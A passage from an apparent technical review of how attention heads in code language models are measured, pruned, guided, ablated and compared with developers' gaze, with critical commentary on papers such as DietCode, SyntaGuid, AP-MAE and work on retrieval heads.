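Choosing which tokens to keep by attention beats both alternatives in every column. In Java search it halves the loss from random removal, but in Python search it is only 0.01 better. Random removal does surprisingly well, so a score close to the full model's is weak evidence that attention found the important tokens. Many functions also lose no tokens, because the limit is 120 and the average Java function in the search data has only about 113.

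Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Is the Best*, argue against using attention to decide what to remove from code. They think the choice should depend on the code, and attention also reflects a model's design and training data. When they ranked the 1,000 tokens with the highest average attention in CodeBERT and in another code model, CodeT5, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. This is a good reason not to use one model's attention to shorten code for another. But it doesn't show that CodeBERT's attention is a poor guide to which tokens CodeBERT relies on, since the two models could rely on different ones.

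Their removal experiments are more direct evidence. They deleted one type of token at a time from Java functions and retrained CodeBERT for code search:

| Removed | Share of all tokens | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.743 |
| Brackets, separators and operators | 51% | 0.722 |
| Control structures, such as `if` and its condition | 12% | 0.715 |
| Method calls | 37% | 0.682 |
| Identifiers, here mainly variables in expressions | 15% | 0.650 |
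| Method signatures | 16% | 0.649 |
| Random tokens | 20% | 0.694 |
| Random tokens | 50% | 0.611 |

Tokens that receive a large share of attention don't always matter much to a model's performance. Separators receive the second-largest share in the Java BERT model, but removing them along with brackets and operators lowers CodeBERT's performance by only 0.021. Removing the same number of random tokens lowers it about six times as much. Identifiers also receive a large share of attention, but deleting identifiers that make up 15% of the tokens does more harm than deleting a random 20%.

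Attention weights reflect contribution better for method signatures. In several studies, signatures receive more attention than any other kind of statement, and they matter most when a model describes code. Removing them took out 11% of the tokens and lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score from 18.58 to 15.86, almost as far as removing half of all tokens at random (15.06).

Wang and colleagues turned these results into SlimCode, which removes punctuation first and signatures last without looking at attention. They compared it with DietCode and random removal on the same task, again retraining CodeBERT each time:

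| Reduction | Random removal | DietCode | SlimCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.740 |
| 20% | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| 30% | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.734 |
| 40% | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.719 |

DietCode does no better than random removal for small reductions but does better for large ones. However, the comparison is biased towards DietCode because random removal takes the stated percentage from every function, whereas DietCode and SlimCode shorten only functions that exceed the reduced limit. At a 40% reduction, a function of 110 tokens loses 44 tokens under random removal and none under DietCode. SlimCode's lead over DietCode is more reliable because both follow the same rule.

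All of these models learned the task from shortened code, so they could adapt to what was missing. The results show which tokens a model can do without when it is trained without them, but a model trained on complete code might still use punctuation. Code search and description also depend heavily on the meaning of names, and brackets could matter much more in a task such as predicting a program's output.

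In *LEANCODE*, a later paper with several of the same researchers, Wang and colleagues went back to using attention and shortened the code only after training. Their method, LeanCode, uses averages of [CLS] attention within each kind of statement. When they removed 40% of every function, CodeBERT's search score fell from 0.726 to 0.697 with LeanCode, to 0.632 with SlimCode and to 0.502 with DietCode.

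This is a better test of what a trained model relies on, and it suggests that attention can be a good guide when it is taken from the right place in the model. But LeanCode differs from DietCode in several ways, so the comparison can't show which of them helps. Wang and colleagues also don't compare against random removal, the simplest check on whether DietCode's scores are useful at all.

Results for larger models are mixed. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether functions matched their descriptions, it was right 85% of the time with complete code. DietCode reduced this to between 56% and 65%, worse than random removal at every level. In the later test with GPT-4o, DietCode scored between 77% and 82%, compared with 82% for complete code. The new prompt included a statement that the code was incomplete, which may have stopped the model from treating missing tokens as a mismatch. Neither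 test used GPT-4's own attention, so they can't show whether the tokens a large model attends to most are the ones it needs.

None of the removal experiments can show what a single head contributes. DietCode averages the attention weights of 144 heads into one score per token, and deleting a token changes the input to all of them. If the search score falls after identifiers are removed, the drop may come from the effect on one head or on many.

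### Training heads to attend to chosen tokens

Another way to test the importance of attention is to change it during training. Gesi and Ahmed (2024), in *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, start from the claim that code models give too much attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. They cite Sharma and Fard, who found the opposite in their Java model. The claim does fit the weights Saad and Sharma measured in CodeBERT.

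Gesi and Ahmed first compared CodeBERT's correct and incorrect answers in a cloze test, where the model fills in a hidden word in a function. Identifiers, modifiers and operators received more attention when the answer was correct. Accuracy was 84.6% when the function's signature received a lot of attention and 74.8% when it received little. As with DietCode's averages, function length could produce this pattern even if attention had no effect, if signatures receive more attention in short functions and short functions are easier.

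Their method, SyntaGuid, provides a stronger test. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each guided head:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{guided heads}}\lVert H-P\rVert_F$$

$H$ is the head's table of attention weights, and $P$ is a target table with 1s in the columns for a chosen type of token, such as identifiers, and 0s elsewhere. The double bars measure the overall difference between the tables, and $\lambda$ falls to zero during training. Since a token's weights sum to 1, a head can't give a weight of 1 to several identifiers. With $k$ identifiers, it gets closest to the target by giving each a weight of $1/k$. The penalty therefore trains a head to spread its attention evenly over all tokens of the chosen type rather than pick out the relevant one.

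| Training | Cloze test accuracy | Clone detection F1 | Java to C#, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 64.57% | 0.941 | 59.00% |
| Towards special tokens or fixed positions | 64.71% | 0.942 | 59.31% |
| Towards neighbouring tokens | 64.86% | 0.938 | 59.73% |
| Both of the above | 64.95% | 0.948 | 60.21% |
| Towards chosen token types and statements | 67.82% | 0.950 | 61.93% |

In the cloze test, guidance towards code syntax improves the score by 3.25 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for the general patterns, so the choice of tokens clearly matters there. In clone detection, syntax guidance is only 0.002 better than the general patterns. Guiding heads towards special tokens or fixed positions, which is the habit SyntaGuid is meant to correct, also improves all three scores slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding any such penalty.

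These gains don't prove that higher weights on syntax tokens caused the better answers. The penalty changes all the model's parameters, including the matrices that determine vector length. It also gives the model a parser's information about which tokens are identifiers, operators or parts of a signature, and CodeBERT could use this outside the guided heads. Gesi and Ahmed guided between a quarter and all of the heads in each layer, so the whole model's improvement doesn't show whether a particular guided head was responsible. To find out, they would have to switch that head off after training and measure the accuracy again.

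## Attention in models that generate code

Generative models give much of their attention to tokens that seem to contribute little, called sinks, and most of the rest to recent text. In one text model, 60% of all attention went to sinks, and about half of the remainder went to the previous 64 tokens. A small group of heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, attend to distant earlier tokens and copy them. Code models have similar heads, but nobody has published comparable measurements of attention across a code model.

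### What changes when a model attends only backwards

Because a generative model attends only backwards, early tokens are available to almost every other token and late tokens to hardly any. This affects the measurements even if a head has no preferences. If such a head spreads its attention evenly, token $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to itself and to each token before it. In an input of $n$ tokens, token $j$ then receives a total of

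$$R_j=\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

If every token in a 1,024-token sequence spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives a total of 7.5 and the last receives 0.001, while the average is 1. Imports and signatures usually come early, so they will seem important in any comparison of totals. Dividing each token's total by the number of tokens that can attend to it helps, but the first token still scores 7.5 times as high as the last.

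The distribution of distances is also skewed. Nearly every token can attend to the token one place back, but only tokens after position 512 can attend 512 places back. In a 1,024-token input, a head that spreads its attention evenly therefore gives about nine times as much attention to distance 1 as to distance 512. A fall in attention with distance is evidence of a preference for nearby code only if it is steeper than the fall that even attention produces.

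The recent context also changes as the model generates code, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. After the model has written 200 tokens, a head that attends only to the last 64 is attending entirely to the model's own code, including any mistakes.

### Idle heads in three student theses

Three bachelor's theses from TU Delft in June 2023 counted "null attention heads", which put an unusually large share of their attention on the first token. The students took the idea from Vig and Belinkov's work on GPT-2 and treated these heads as idle. They shared supervisors and tested the same six programming languages, but each used a different model and a different definition of a null head.

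*A Study on the Impact of Common Code Structures* (Popescu, 2023) examined CodeParrot. *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion* (Keeler, 2023) used a small version of CodeGen. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements* (Mekkes, 2023) studied PolyCoder and compared user-defined names with the programming language's own words.

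| | Popescu | Keeler | Mekkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | CodeParrot, 110 million parameters | CodeGen, 350 million | PolyCoder, 400 million |
| Layers | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| A head is null if the first token receives | at least 50% of its attention | more than 70% or 80% | a share in the top 5% of sampled heads |
| Where null heads occur | none in layers 1–4, most in layers 10 and 11 | noticeably more from layer 12 onwards | none in the early layers, more in later ones |

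In CodeParrot, the average ratio of null heads to other heads was between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on the language, but it differed greatly between layers. Popescu sampled one random head per layer from each file, giving 125 heads per layer for each language and type of token. In layer 11, 67 of the 125 heads for common Go tokens were null.

These heads still put an average of 30–48% of their attention on the code, and the other 52–70% on the first token.

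Popescu suggests that late heads have less to do because the model has already reached its prediction. He measured when this happens with a tuned lens, a small trained converter that turns each layer's vectors into a prediction. For common Java tokens, such as keywords, the right answer first appeared at layer 3.5 on average, compared with 6.3 for less common tokens. If Popescu is right, less common tokens should have fewer null heads, but the two groups had similar numbers.

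The test could hardly have found a difference, though. Popescu adds up the attention to the first token from all 1,024 tokens in the context, but only the last of them is directly involved in predicting the next token, so the total would be almost the same whatever the next token was.

The same problem affects Mekkes's result for user-defined names. He compared inputs involving `start`, a common variable name, with inputs involving the keyword `else`, using 60 samples of each. In later layers, the fraction of null heads was 7% higher for `start`, which he describes as a two- to threefold increase. If he means percentage points, the fraction was about 4–7% for `else` and 11–14% for `start`. Because he also adds up attention over the whole context, the difference may come from the files he happened to sample. Testing one word of each kind also provides little evidence about names and keywords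 in general. A much better test would use many names and keywords and count only the attention from the position where the model makes its prediction.

The heads Mekkes calls null also meet a weaker definition. In about 46,000 samples, no PolyCoder head put more than 15% of its attention on the first token, so none would have met the other two definitions. PolyCoder may have attention sinks at other positions, but he did not check.

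Keeler found the most null heads in Java, but she calls her conclusions "not very definitive" and says the count added nothing to earlier work. The theses are reasonable evidence that attention to the first token grows with depth in two small code models. They don't show that the null heads contribute nothing, because none of the students measured the heads' output or switched any off.

### A few distant tokens and many recent ones

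Researchers have studied attention in larger models to reduce memory use. A generative model stores the key and value of every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and this store takes up a lot of memory when the input is long. To find out which tokens were worth keeping, Huang, Hsiu and colleagues (2025), in *KV Admission*, recorded attention in Llama-3.1-8B, a general text model, while it summarised a long piece of code from The Stack, a public collection of source code.

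A small number of tokens received most of the attention. Others were useful only briefly, and which tokens these were depended on the head:

| | Token 383 | Token 1185 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 19 | high attention from later tokens throughout | almost none |
| Layer 22, head 6 | high attention from the next few tokens, then almost none | a main target of attention |

The second head is therefore local for one token and long-range for another, so a single locality score that averaged the two would not describe either accurately. Huang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a design, so the examples show that such patterns exist but not how common they are.

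They then trained a small filter to select, for each head, which tokens to keep available after they left a window of recent text. On a passage from Wikipedia, the filter kept mainly punctuation for some heads and mainly newlines, function words, names or numbers for others. Such differences between heads in one model may be another reason why studies disagree about which type of token matters most.

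A much fuller count exists for prose. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He first set aside the sinks and then sorted the remaining attention by where it went. Multiplying his shares by the 40% of attention that does not go to sinks gives the last column:

| Where attention goes | Share without sinks | Share of all attention |
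|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 60% |
| The token itself | 7.2% | 3% |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 3% |
| Tokens 2–64 places back | 37.2% | 15% |
| Content words at least 65 places back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 places back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Other patterns, such as sentence starts and repeated words | 11.7% | 5% |

Apart from sinks, local attention is the largest category, but more than a third of non-sink attention goes to tokens at least 65 positions back. About half of this long-range attention goes to punctuation and words such as articles, which Oskin thinks serve much the same purpose as sinks.

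These proportions hardly change with depth. Local attention makes up 48–57% of the non-sink total in every group of layers, and distant content words make up 18–19%. The share going to sinks does change. It is highest near the start of the network, at 84% in layer 2, and is only 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. Contrary to what the theses would suggest, then, heads don't become more idle with depth in all generative models. Oskin also counts more tokens as sinks than the students did, so the different definitions could explain part of the disagreement.

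His census suggests that a head can be idle on some tokens and active on others. He counted how often each head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks. The median head did this for 3.8% of tokens, and a quarter of heads did it for more than 22.6%. Most heads also mix several kinds of attention. The median head gives only 23% of its non-sink attention to the category it attends to most.

These percentages may not apply to code. Oskin treats all newlines and the first 64 tokens of a passage as sinks. In a Python file, newlines separate statements, and the first 64 tokens may contain imports or a function signature that the model needs. Code also repeats names exactly, which could lead heads to attend further back. Running the census on source files, with newlines and opening tokens counted separately, would show how much the pattern changes.

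### Heads that retrieve distant text

The amount of attention a head gives to distant tokens is a poor measure of how useful those tokens are. Oskin used the attention of selected heads to predict Mistral's next word and measured how much this improved on a simple word-counting method. Heads that attend to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9–16 places back improved agreement with Mistral by at most 0.08 percentage points. Sixteen heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it improved agreement by about 1.6 points.

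Researchers call these retrieval heads. Thirteen of the sixteen were identified in both halves of Oskin's data, and all thirteen are in layers 15 to 22. This test measures only direct copying, so local heads may still matter a great deal, because they prepare information that later layers use.

Retrieval heads also exist in a recent code model. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored every head of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for its ability to recall distant text. Only a small group of heads scored highly, and almost all were in the second half of the network. Largely the same heads scored highly on different inputs. A related model trained for general reasoning had a similar arrangement of heads, so specialising in code does not seem to have produced this arrangement.

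*Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) examined a more specific kind of copying in three small code models. When such a model starts to write a function, it may produce real code or a placeholder such as `# Your code here`, and a neighbouring function can influence the choice. The researchers picked the 16 heads (2–4% of all heads) that attended most to the neighbour's body when the model was about to make this choice. Switching them off removed 28–58% of the neighbour's influence, while switching off 16 random heads from the same layers removed at most 4%.

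So a few heads account for much of this influence, but a large part must come from elsewhere in the model. Most of the important heads also failed a standard test for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current sequence and predict that it will continue the same way. Matching repeated text therefore explains only a small part of how the models use the neighbouring function.

An attention head can attend to the right place without helping the model produce the right answer. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) studied how a model chooses the number of closing parentheses. Two late heads contributed most when the answer was two parentheses. When it was three or four, one of them still helped but the other pushed the model towards a wrong answer, even though the two heads had similar attention patterns.

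### The same heads in different programming languages

In *Beyond Syntax*, a short study from Durham University, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo used variable types to test whether attention heads follow the meaning of code or just the word order of one language. They looked for heads in which a variable's name gives its highest attention weight to the variable's type in all their generated Python, Java and Go examples. They found such heads in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, which are general text models that can also process code.

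Java puts the type before the name, as in `int x`, so a previous-token head could find the type. Python and Go put it after the name, as in `x: int` and `var x int`, so a model that only attends backwards can't link the name to its type until the name appears again. A head that finds the type in all three languages must therefore do more than attend to a fixed position.

North and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read a variable's type from the model's vectors. Probes trained on one language often worked on the others, with accuracies of 72% to 100%. This suggests that the models represent types in a similar way across languages. When the researchers switched off the heads they had found, accuracy fell, but by very different amounts:

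| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, each model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, without the type heads | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B, without the type heads | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B, without the type heads | 44% | 98% | 91% |

Each figure is for a probe trained and tested on the same language. North and colleagues speculate that the models may translate other languages into something like Python internally. A simpler explanation for Java is that the type is next to the name, so ordinary local heads can supply it. This explanation doesn't account for the high Go scores in two of the models.

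The study also lacks a comparison with switching off random heads, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model. The probes measure whether the type can be read from the vectors, not whether the model writes worse code without that information.

### Attention to the prompt as the code grows

A programmer's request comes at the start of the input, and the model's own code gradually separates it from the point where the model is writing. Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured how this affects attention in five code models. They combined the heads of the last layer and calculated the prompt's share of attention:

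$$\alpha(x)=\frac{\text{attention}(x)}{\text{attention}(x)+\sum_i \text{attention}(t_i)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the $t_i$ are the tokens written so far. The share fell over the first 400 tokens in all five models. A second measure, based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input token, fell in a similar way.

The prompt's share of attention would fall even if a head spread its attention evenly. A 150-token prompt would get 50% of the attention after the model has written 150 tokens, and 27% after 400. Tian and Zhang don't compare their curves with this baseline, so it's unclear whether the models neglect the prompt or just have more text to attend to. The prompt's share also includes the first token, so if that token is an attention sink, the share could overstate how much the model uses the prompt.

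They link the decline to errors by showing that incorrect programs are longer than correct ones, even among problems of the same difficulty. But a model that has misunderstood a problem may write more code, so the extra length could be a result of the error.

Their stronger evidence comes from increasing the prompt's influence. At each step, the model scores possible next tokens twice, once normally and once with the chosen part of the prompt masked. The method then exaggerates the difference:

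$$\text{new score}=\omega\cdot\text{score}_{\text{full}}+(1-\omega)\cdot\text{score}_{\text{masked}}$$

Suppose one token scores 3.0 with the prompt and 1.0 without it, while another scores 3.2 and 3.0. The model would normally choose the second. With $\omega=1.25$, the scores become 3.5 and 3.25, and it chooses the first, whose score depends more on the prompt.

Tian and Zhang tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Their main results use the method only after the model's first answer has failed the tests, so it can fix failures but never spoil a correct answer. They also report what happens when it is always on:

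| Model | Original | Always on | Only after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | 15.3% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 33.6% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| StarCoder2, 15B | 67.7% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33B | 81.7% | 84.7% | 86.2% |

The largest gain, 12.9 percentage points, shrinks to 7.6 when the method is always on. The average gain in that setting, 4.7 points, is a fairer estimate of how much it helps to give the prompt more influence. The improvement is still clear, which means that these models often have the information they need but give it too little influence.

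This doesn't prove that weak attention was the cause, because the method changes the final scores, not the attention weights. The results by prompt length are also hard to reconcile with the idea that generated code simply dilutes attention to the prompt. The method gained 11.7 points on the longest third of prompts and only 1.1 on the shortest, yet a long prompt should keep a larger share of attention for the same amount of generated code. Long prompts may instead contain more requirements for the model to miss.

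A single attention share for the last layer can also hide differences between heads. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) compared each head's attention to code with its attention to instructions in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model had to predict the output of programs, some of which the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. When they steered the model's attention and it answered correctly, the shift towards code became more selective, and some heads that already favoured code favoured it more strongly. Similarly, the prompt's average share could fall without any change in the few heads that retrieve instructions.

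### Comparison with developers' gaze

Tian and Zhang also tried strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as important. This improved results on HumanEval by 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 for strengthening the whole description. Programmers' judgments of importance may therefore be an imperfect guide to which words help a model.

Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, compared people and models more directly by giving 25 developers and three generative models the same questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as whether two threads could block each other. They tracked the developers' eyes over 92 sessions. The rank correlation between the total attention a model gave each part of the code and the time developers spent looking at it was 0.22 for the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen and 0.04 for GPT-J, which learned mainly from ordinary text.

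The researchers then tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Developers look both up and down a file, while a generative model attends only upwards. The new method, follow-up attention, addresses this by comparing the attention that two tokens receive in consecutive layers. If the same later tokens attend to both, the method links them, whichever comes first in the file.

| Predictor of the next lines | Overlap with the developer's top three |
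|---|---|
| Follow-up attention | 47% |
| Largest weight from any head, mirrored to cover both directions | 44.6% |
| Another developer's session | 42.3% |
| First-layer attention, mirrored | 42.3% |

The 47% measures how many of the three most likely lines match, although Paltenghi and colleagues describe it as accuracy in predicting the next line. On average, follow-up attention gets 1.4 of the three right, and another developer's session gets 1.3. But in the full ranking of lines, developers correlated more strongly with one another (0.56) than with follow-up attention (0.49).

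Closeness is unlikely to explain the whole match between attention and gaze, because the researchers adjusted the gaze data for developers' tendency to look at nearby code. Repeated words and similar names could explain more of it. Early layers predicted gaze better than late ones, and the researchers suggest that even the vectors before the first layer might be enough to predict it. CodeGen answered 39% of the questions at least partly correctly, compared with almost 70% for the developers, so a model can attend to similar code without understanding the program as well.

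## What happens when heads are switched off, altered or restricted

A model can depend on heads that account for very little of its attention. In one study of text models, switching off 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score to below 50 out of 100 on a test that involved finding one sentence in a long document. A model may also depend on the distant attention of a head that attends mostly to nearby text. The largest experiment on code used inputs of only 256 tokens, so it can't show how much distant attention matters in long files.

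### Attention patterns in StarCoder2

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated a head's attention weights as a 256-by-256 image. Each row is a token that gives attention, each column is a token that receives it, and brighter points are larger weights. Popescu and Mekkes, both on the team, had earlier counted null heads in smaller code models.

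AP-MAE is an image model trained to fill in the hidden half of pictures of attention patterns. The 72 million training pictures came from the versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, which have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. They were recorded as StarCoder2 filled gaps in Java files that were not in its training data, and only cases where it filled the gaps correctly were used. An image model trained on one version could also fill in pictures from the other two with somewhat larger errors, so the three versions must produce similar patterns.

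Katzy and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each attention weight, because the few tokens that receive most of the attention would otherwise have dominated the pictures. A weight of 0.1 is 100 times as large as a weight of 0.001, but its logarithm is only 4.6 higher. This makes faint patterns easier to see, but it also means that a clear shape in a picture may represent very little attention.

They then sorted each head's pictures into groups of similar ones and described three kinds of shape:

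- Diagonal bands lie close to the main diagonal, where tokens attend to the few tokens before them. Katzy and colleagues compare these to induction heads, but ordinary local attention produces the same band. An induction head should produce a diagonal further away, at the distance between a sequence and its earlier copy.
- Vertical lines appear where many later tokens attend to the same earlier token. The researchers connect them with heads that attend to rare words or single letters, though an attention sink would look the same.
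- Squares are blocks of high attention that recur at different sizes. The researchers believe that nobody had described them before.

The squares disappeared when the input was a random series of tokens, and Katzy and colleagues suggest that they mark heads doing meaningful computation. However, random tokens lack both the structure of code and its usual vocabulary and repeated names. Shuffling the tokens of a real file would remove the structure but keep the vocabulary and names, which would show whether the squares depend on the structure or on the words.

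Some heads produce many more kinds of picture than others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most heads' pictures fall into only a few groups. Variety is much greater in the 7-billion-parameter model, particularly in later layers, but the 15-billion-parameter model has fewer highly varied heads, so variety doesn't simply increase with size. The number of groups may exaggerate how many different things a head does, because the image model put similar squares of different sizes into separate groups.

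### Predicting and changing StarCoder2's answers

Katzy and colleagues next tested whether the patterns reveal mistakes. For each of ten completion tasks, they trained a classifier to judge whether StarCoder2's next token was right, using only the group that each head's picture fell into. Half the samples were right, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 55% and 60% for identifiers, strings and true-or-false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. Most of the useful information came from a few heads, which differed from task to task.

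A pattern that accompanies mistakes doesn't necessarily cause them, so the researchers also switched heads off by setting their output to zero. They chose heads with a strong influence on the classifier and tested each choice on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong.

The best result was a net gain of 271 correct predictions out of 2,000 tested, for line endings in the largest model. This is the 13.6% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. For strings, the best gain in any model was 112, or 5.6%.

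The larger gain may not carry over to ordinary use, because the right answer in the line-ending task is always to end the line. If switching off a few heads just makes the model more likely to end a line, it will correct many errors in this task without causing new ones. Testing the same change in places where the line should continue would show whether this happened.

The test also contains far more errors than a good model normally makes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and switching off some heads corrects 300 of 1,000 errors but spoils 29 of 1,000 right answers, a net gain of 271 in the test. In ordinary use, the same change would correct 3% of all predictions and spoil 2.6%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points.

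Switching off too many of the selected heads made every right answer wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 100 to 200 heads for strings and 200 to 400 for line endings, depending on which heads the researchers removed. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the selected heads must matter more than most.

But the classifier failed to identify which heads were helping. Accuracy rose at first whether the researchers removed heads it associated with right answers or heads it associated with wrong ones. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several groups of heads compete to produce an answer. Removing a few heads may settle the competition, and removing many may destroy the last group that works. They say this needs more research.

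The study's fixed input length of 256 tokens limits its findings about range, because no token can attend more than 255 places back, or about two average Java functions. A head that normally finds a definition 2,000 tokens earlier would have no definition to attend to, and its picture might show only a vertical line at an attention sink. Removing that head would seem harmless, even if the model needed it in a longer file. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed length misses how patterns change with input length, and recommend testing other lengths.

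### Following a value through a chain of assignments

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces for a slightly different input. This can show what information the head carries, whereas switching the head off can show only that it matters. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* applies activation patching to a transformer with 12 layers of 8 heads each.

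This model has 37.8 million parameters and learned only from 450,000 synthetic programs of 17 lines each, with no real code or English, so it is not a pretrained code model like CodeBERT or StarCoder2. The experiment shows what attention heads can learn to do, but not that the heads in those two models work the same way.

Suppose a program contains the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, scattered among irrelevant assignments, and ends with the query `#z:`. The patching works as follows:

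1. Run the model on the program. It answers 8.
2. Change the 8 to another number, such as 3, and run the model again. It answers 3. Save the output of every head at every token.
3. Run the original program again, but replace the output of one head at one token with the saved output.
4. Measure how much the model's score for 3 rises. A large rise means that this head carries information about the number to that token.
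5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head and token.

The results show which heads move the number along the chain. Head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

| Stage in the example | Heads |
|---|---|
| First hop, to the `b` in `q = b` | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops, to the `q` in `z = q` and the `z` in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the final colon, where the model gives its answer | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

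Eight of the 96 heads therefore perform most of this computation, and head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops. The layer-11 heads show how local attention can deliver distant information. By layer 10, the number has reached the `z` in the query, immediately before the colon, so the layer-11 heads can read it from the previous token. A locality score would count this as local attention, although the number first appeared many lines earlier.

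The model also kept the shortcut it had learned earlier in training. When the number is on the first line of the program, an early layer sends it straight to the final colon. The researchers excluded programs with answers on the first two lines when they identified the heads in the table. Averaging over all programs would have made the heads that follow chains seem less important.

The model learned to follow chains from examples of up to four hops but remained accurate on chains of up to 13, unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. When the shortcut applied, accuracy fell as the chain grew longer.

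Probes that read the model's vectors at the end of each line recovered at most 31% of the values assigned to variables, even though the model answered more than 99.9% of queries correctly. The researchers conclude that the model moves the values it needs between tokens instead of keeping a complete record of the program in one place.

The longest link in these programs spans fewer than 70 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the same method works across a long source file.

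### How researchers identify retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test to identify retrieval heads, which copy from earlier text. They planted a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One planted sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

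As the model writes its answer, a head is credited with copying a token if two conditions hold. Its largest attention weight must fall on a token in the planted sentence, and the model must write that same token next. The head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the planted sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

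Retrieval heads make up less than 5% of heads according to the paper's abstract, but 3–6%, depending on the model, in the detailed results. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), for example, still uses the procedure.

The definition leaves out many heads that may use distant text. A head that helps the model choose a suitable method by attending to a variable's declaration scores zero, because the model doesn't write the declaration again. A head that gives 60% of its attention to a sink and 40% to the correct token also scores zero, because only the largest weight counts. The proportion of heads that retrieve useful information from a distance could therefore be well above 5%.

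Wu and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads they had found and confirmed that these heads matter. With the 50 strongest retrieval heads off, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, while switching off 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. As more retrieval heads were switched off, the models first left out details and later invented answers. Switching off retrieval heads in a Mistral model also lowered its scores on questions about news articles, by 9% in one test and 23% in another.

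A head that retrieves text in one case can be idle in another. When a model with its heads intact produced a made-up answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

A fixed list of retrieval heads doesn't show how much the active heads change as a model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately to each token the model generated. They also report the entropy of the heads' activity, which measures how evenly the copying is spread among them. The last column converts this entropy to the number of equally active heads that would give the same value.

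| Model | All heads | Active per token, on average | Active at least once | Equivalent number of equally active heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13 | 238 | 45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 10 | 149 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20 | 415 | 61 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6 | 172 | 134 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6 | 176 | 35 |

The 238 active heads in Llama-3.1-8B are almost a quarter of the total, compared with the earlier figure of less than 5%. A head is counted if it copies even one token, so the count will tend to rise with the amount of text tested. The 45 equally active heads are 4.4% of the total, in line with the earlier estimate. A few heads do most of the copying, and many others copy occasionally.

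To test whether heads that copy only occasionally matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model once for each token, noted which heads were copying, and ran it again with those heads switched off. This damaged recall much more than switching off the same average number of heads from the fixed list of strongest ones. The comparison favours removing the active heads, since these are by definition attending to the right answer, while the fixed list may leave some of them in place. Even so, it shows that the heads that are strongest on average can't be solely responsible for recalling every token.

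These experiments also show that an average could easily hide long-range attention. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,024 heads retrieve distant text for one token in 20, putting all their attention on it. This retrieval accounts for about 0.24% of the model's attention. If it disappeared, averages over heads and tokens would hardly change, but the model might no longer be able to retrieve a name from the start of a file.

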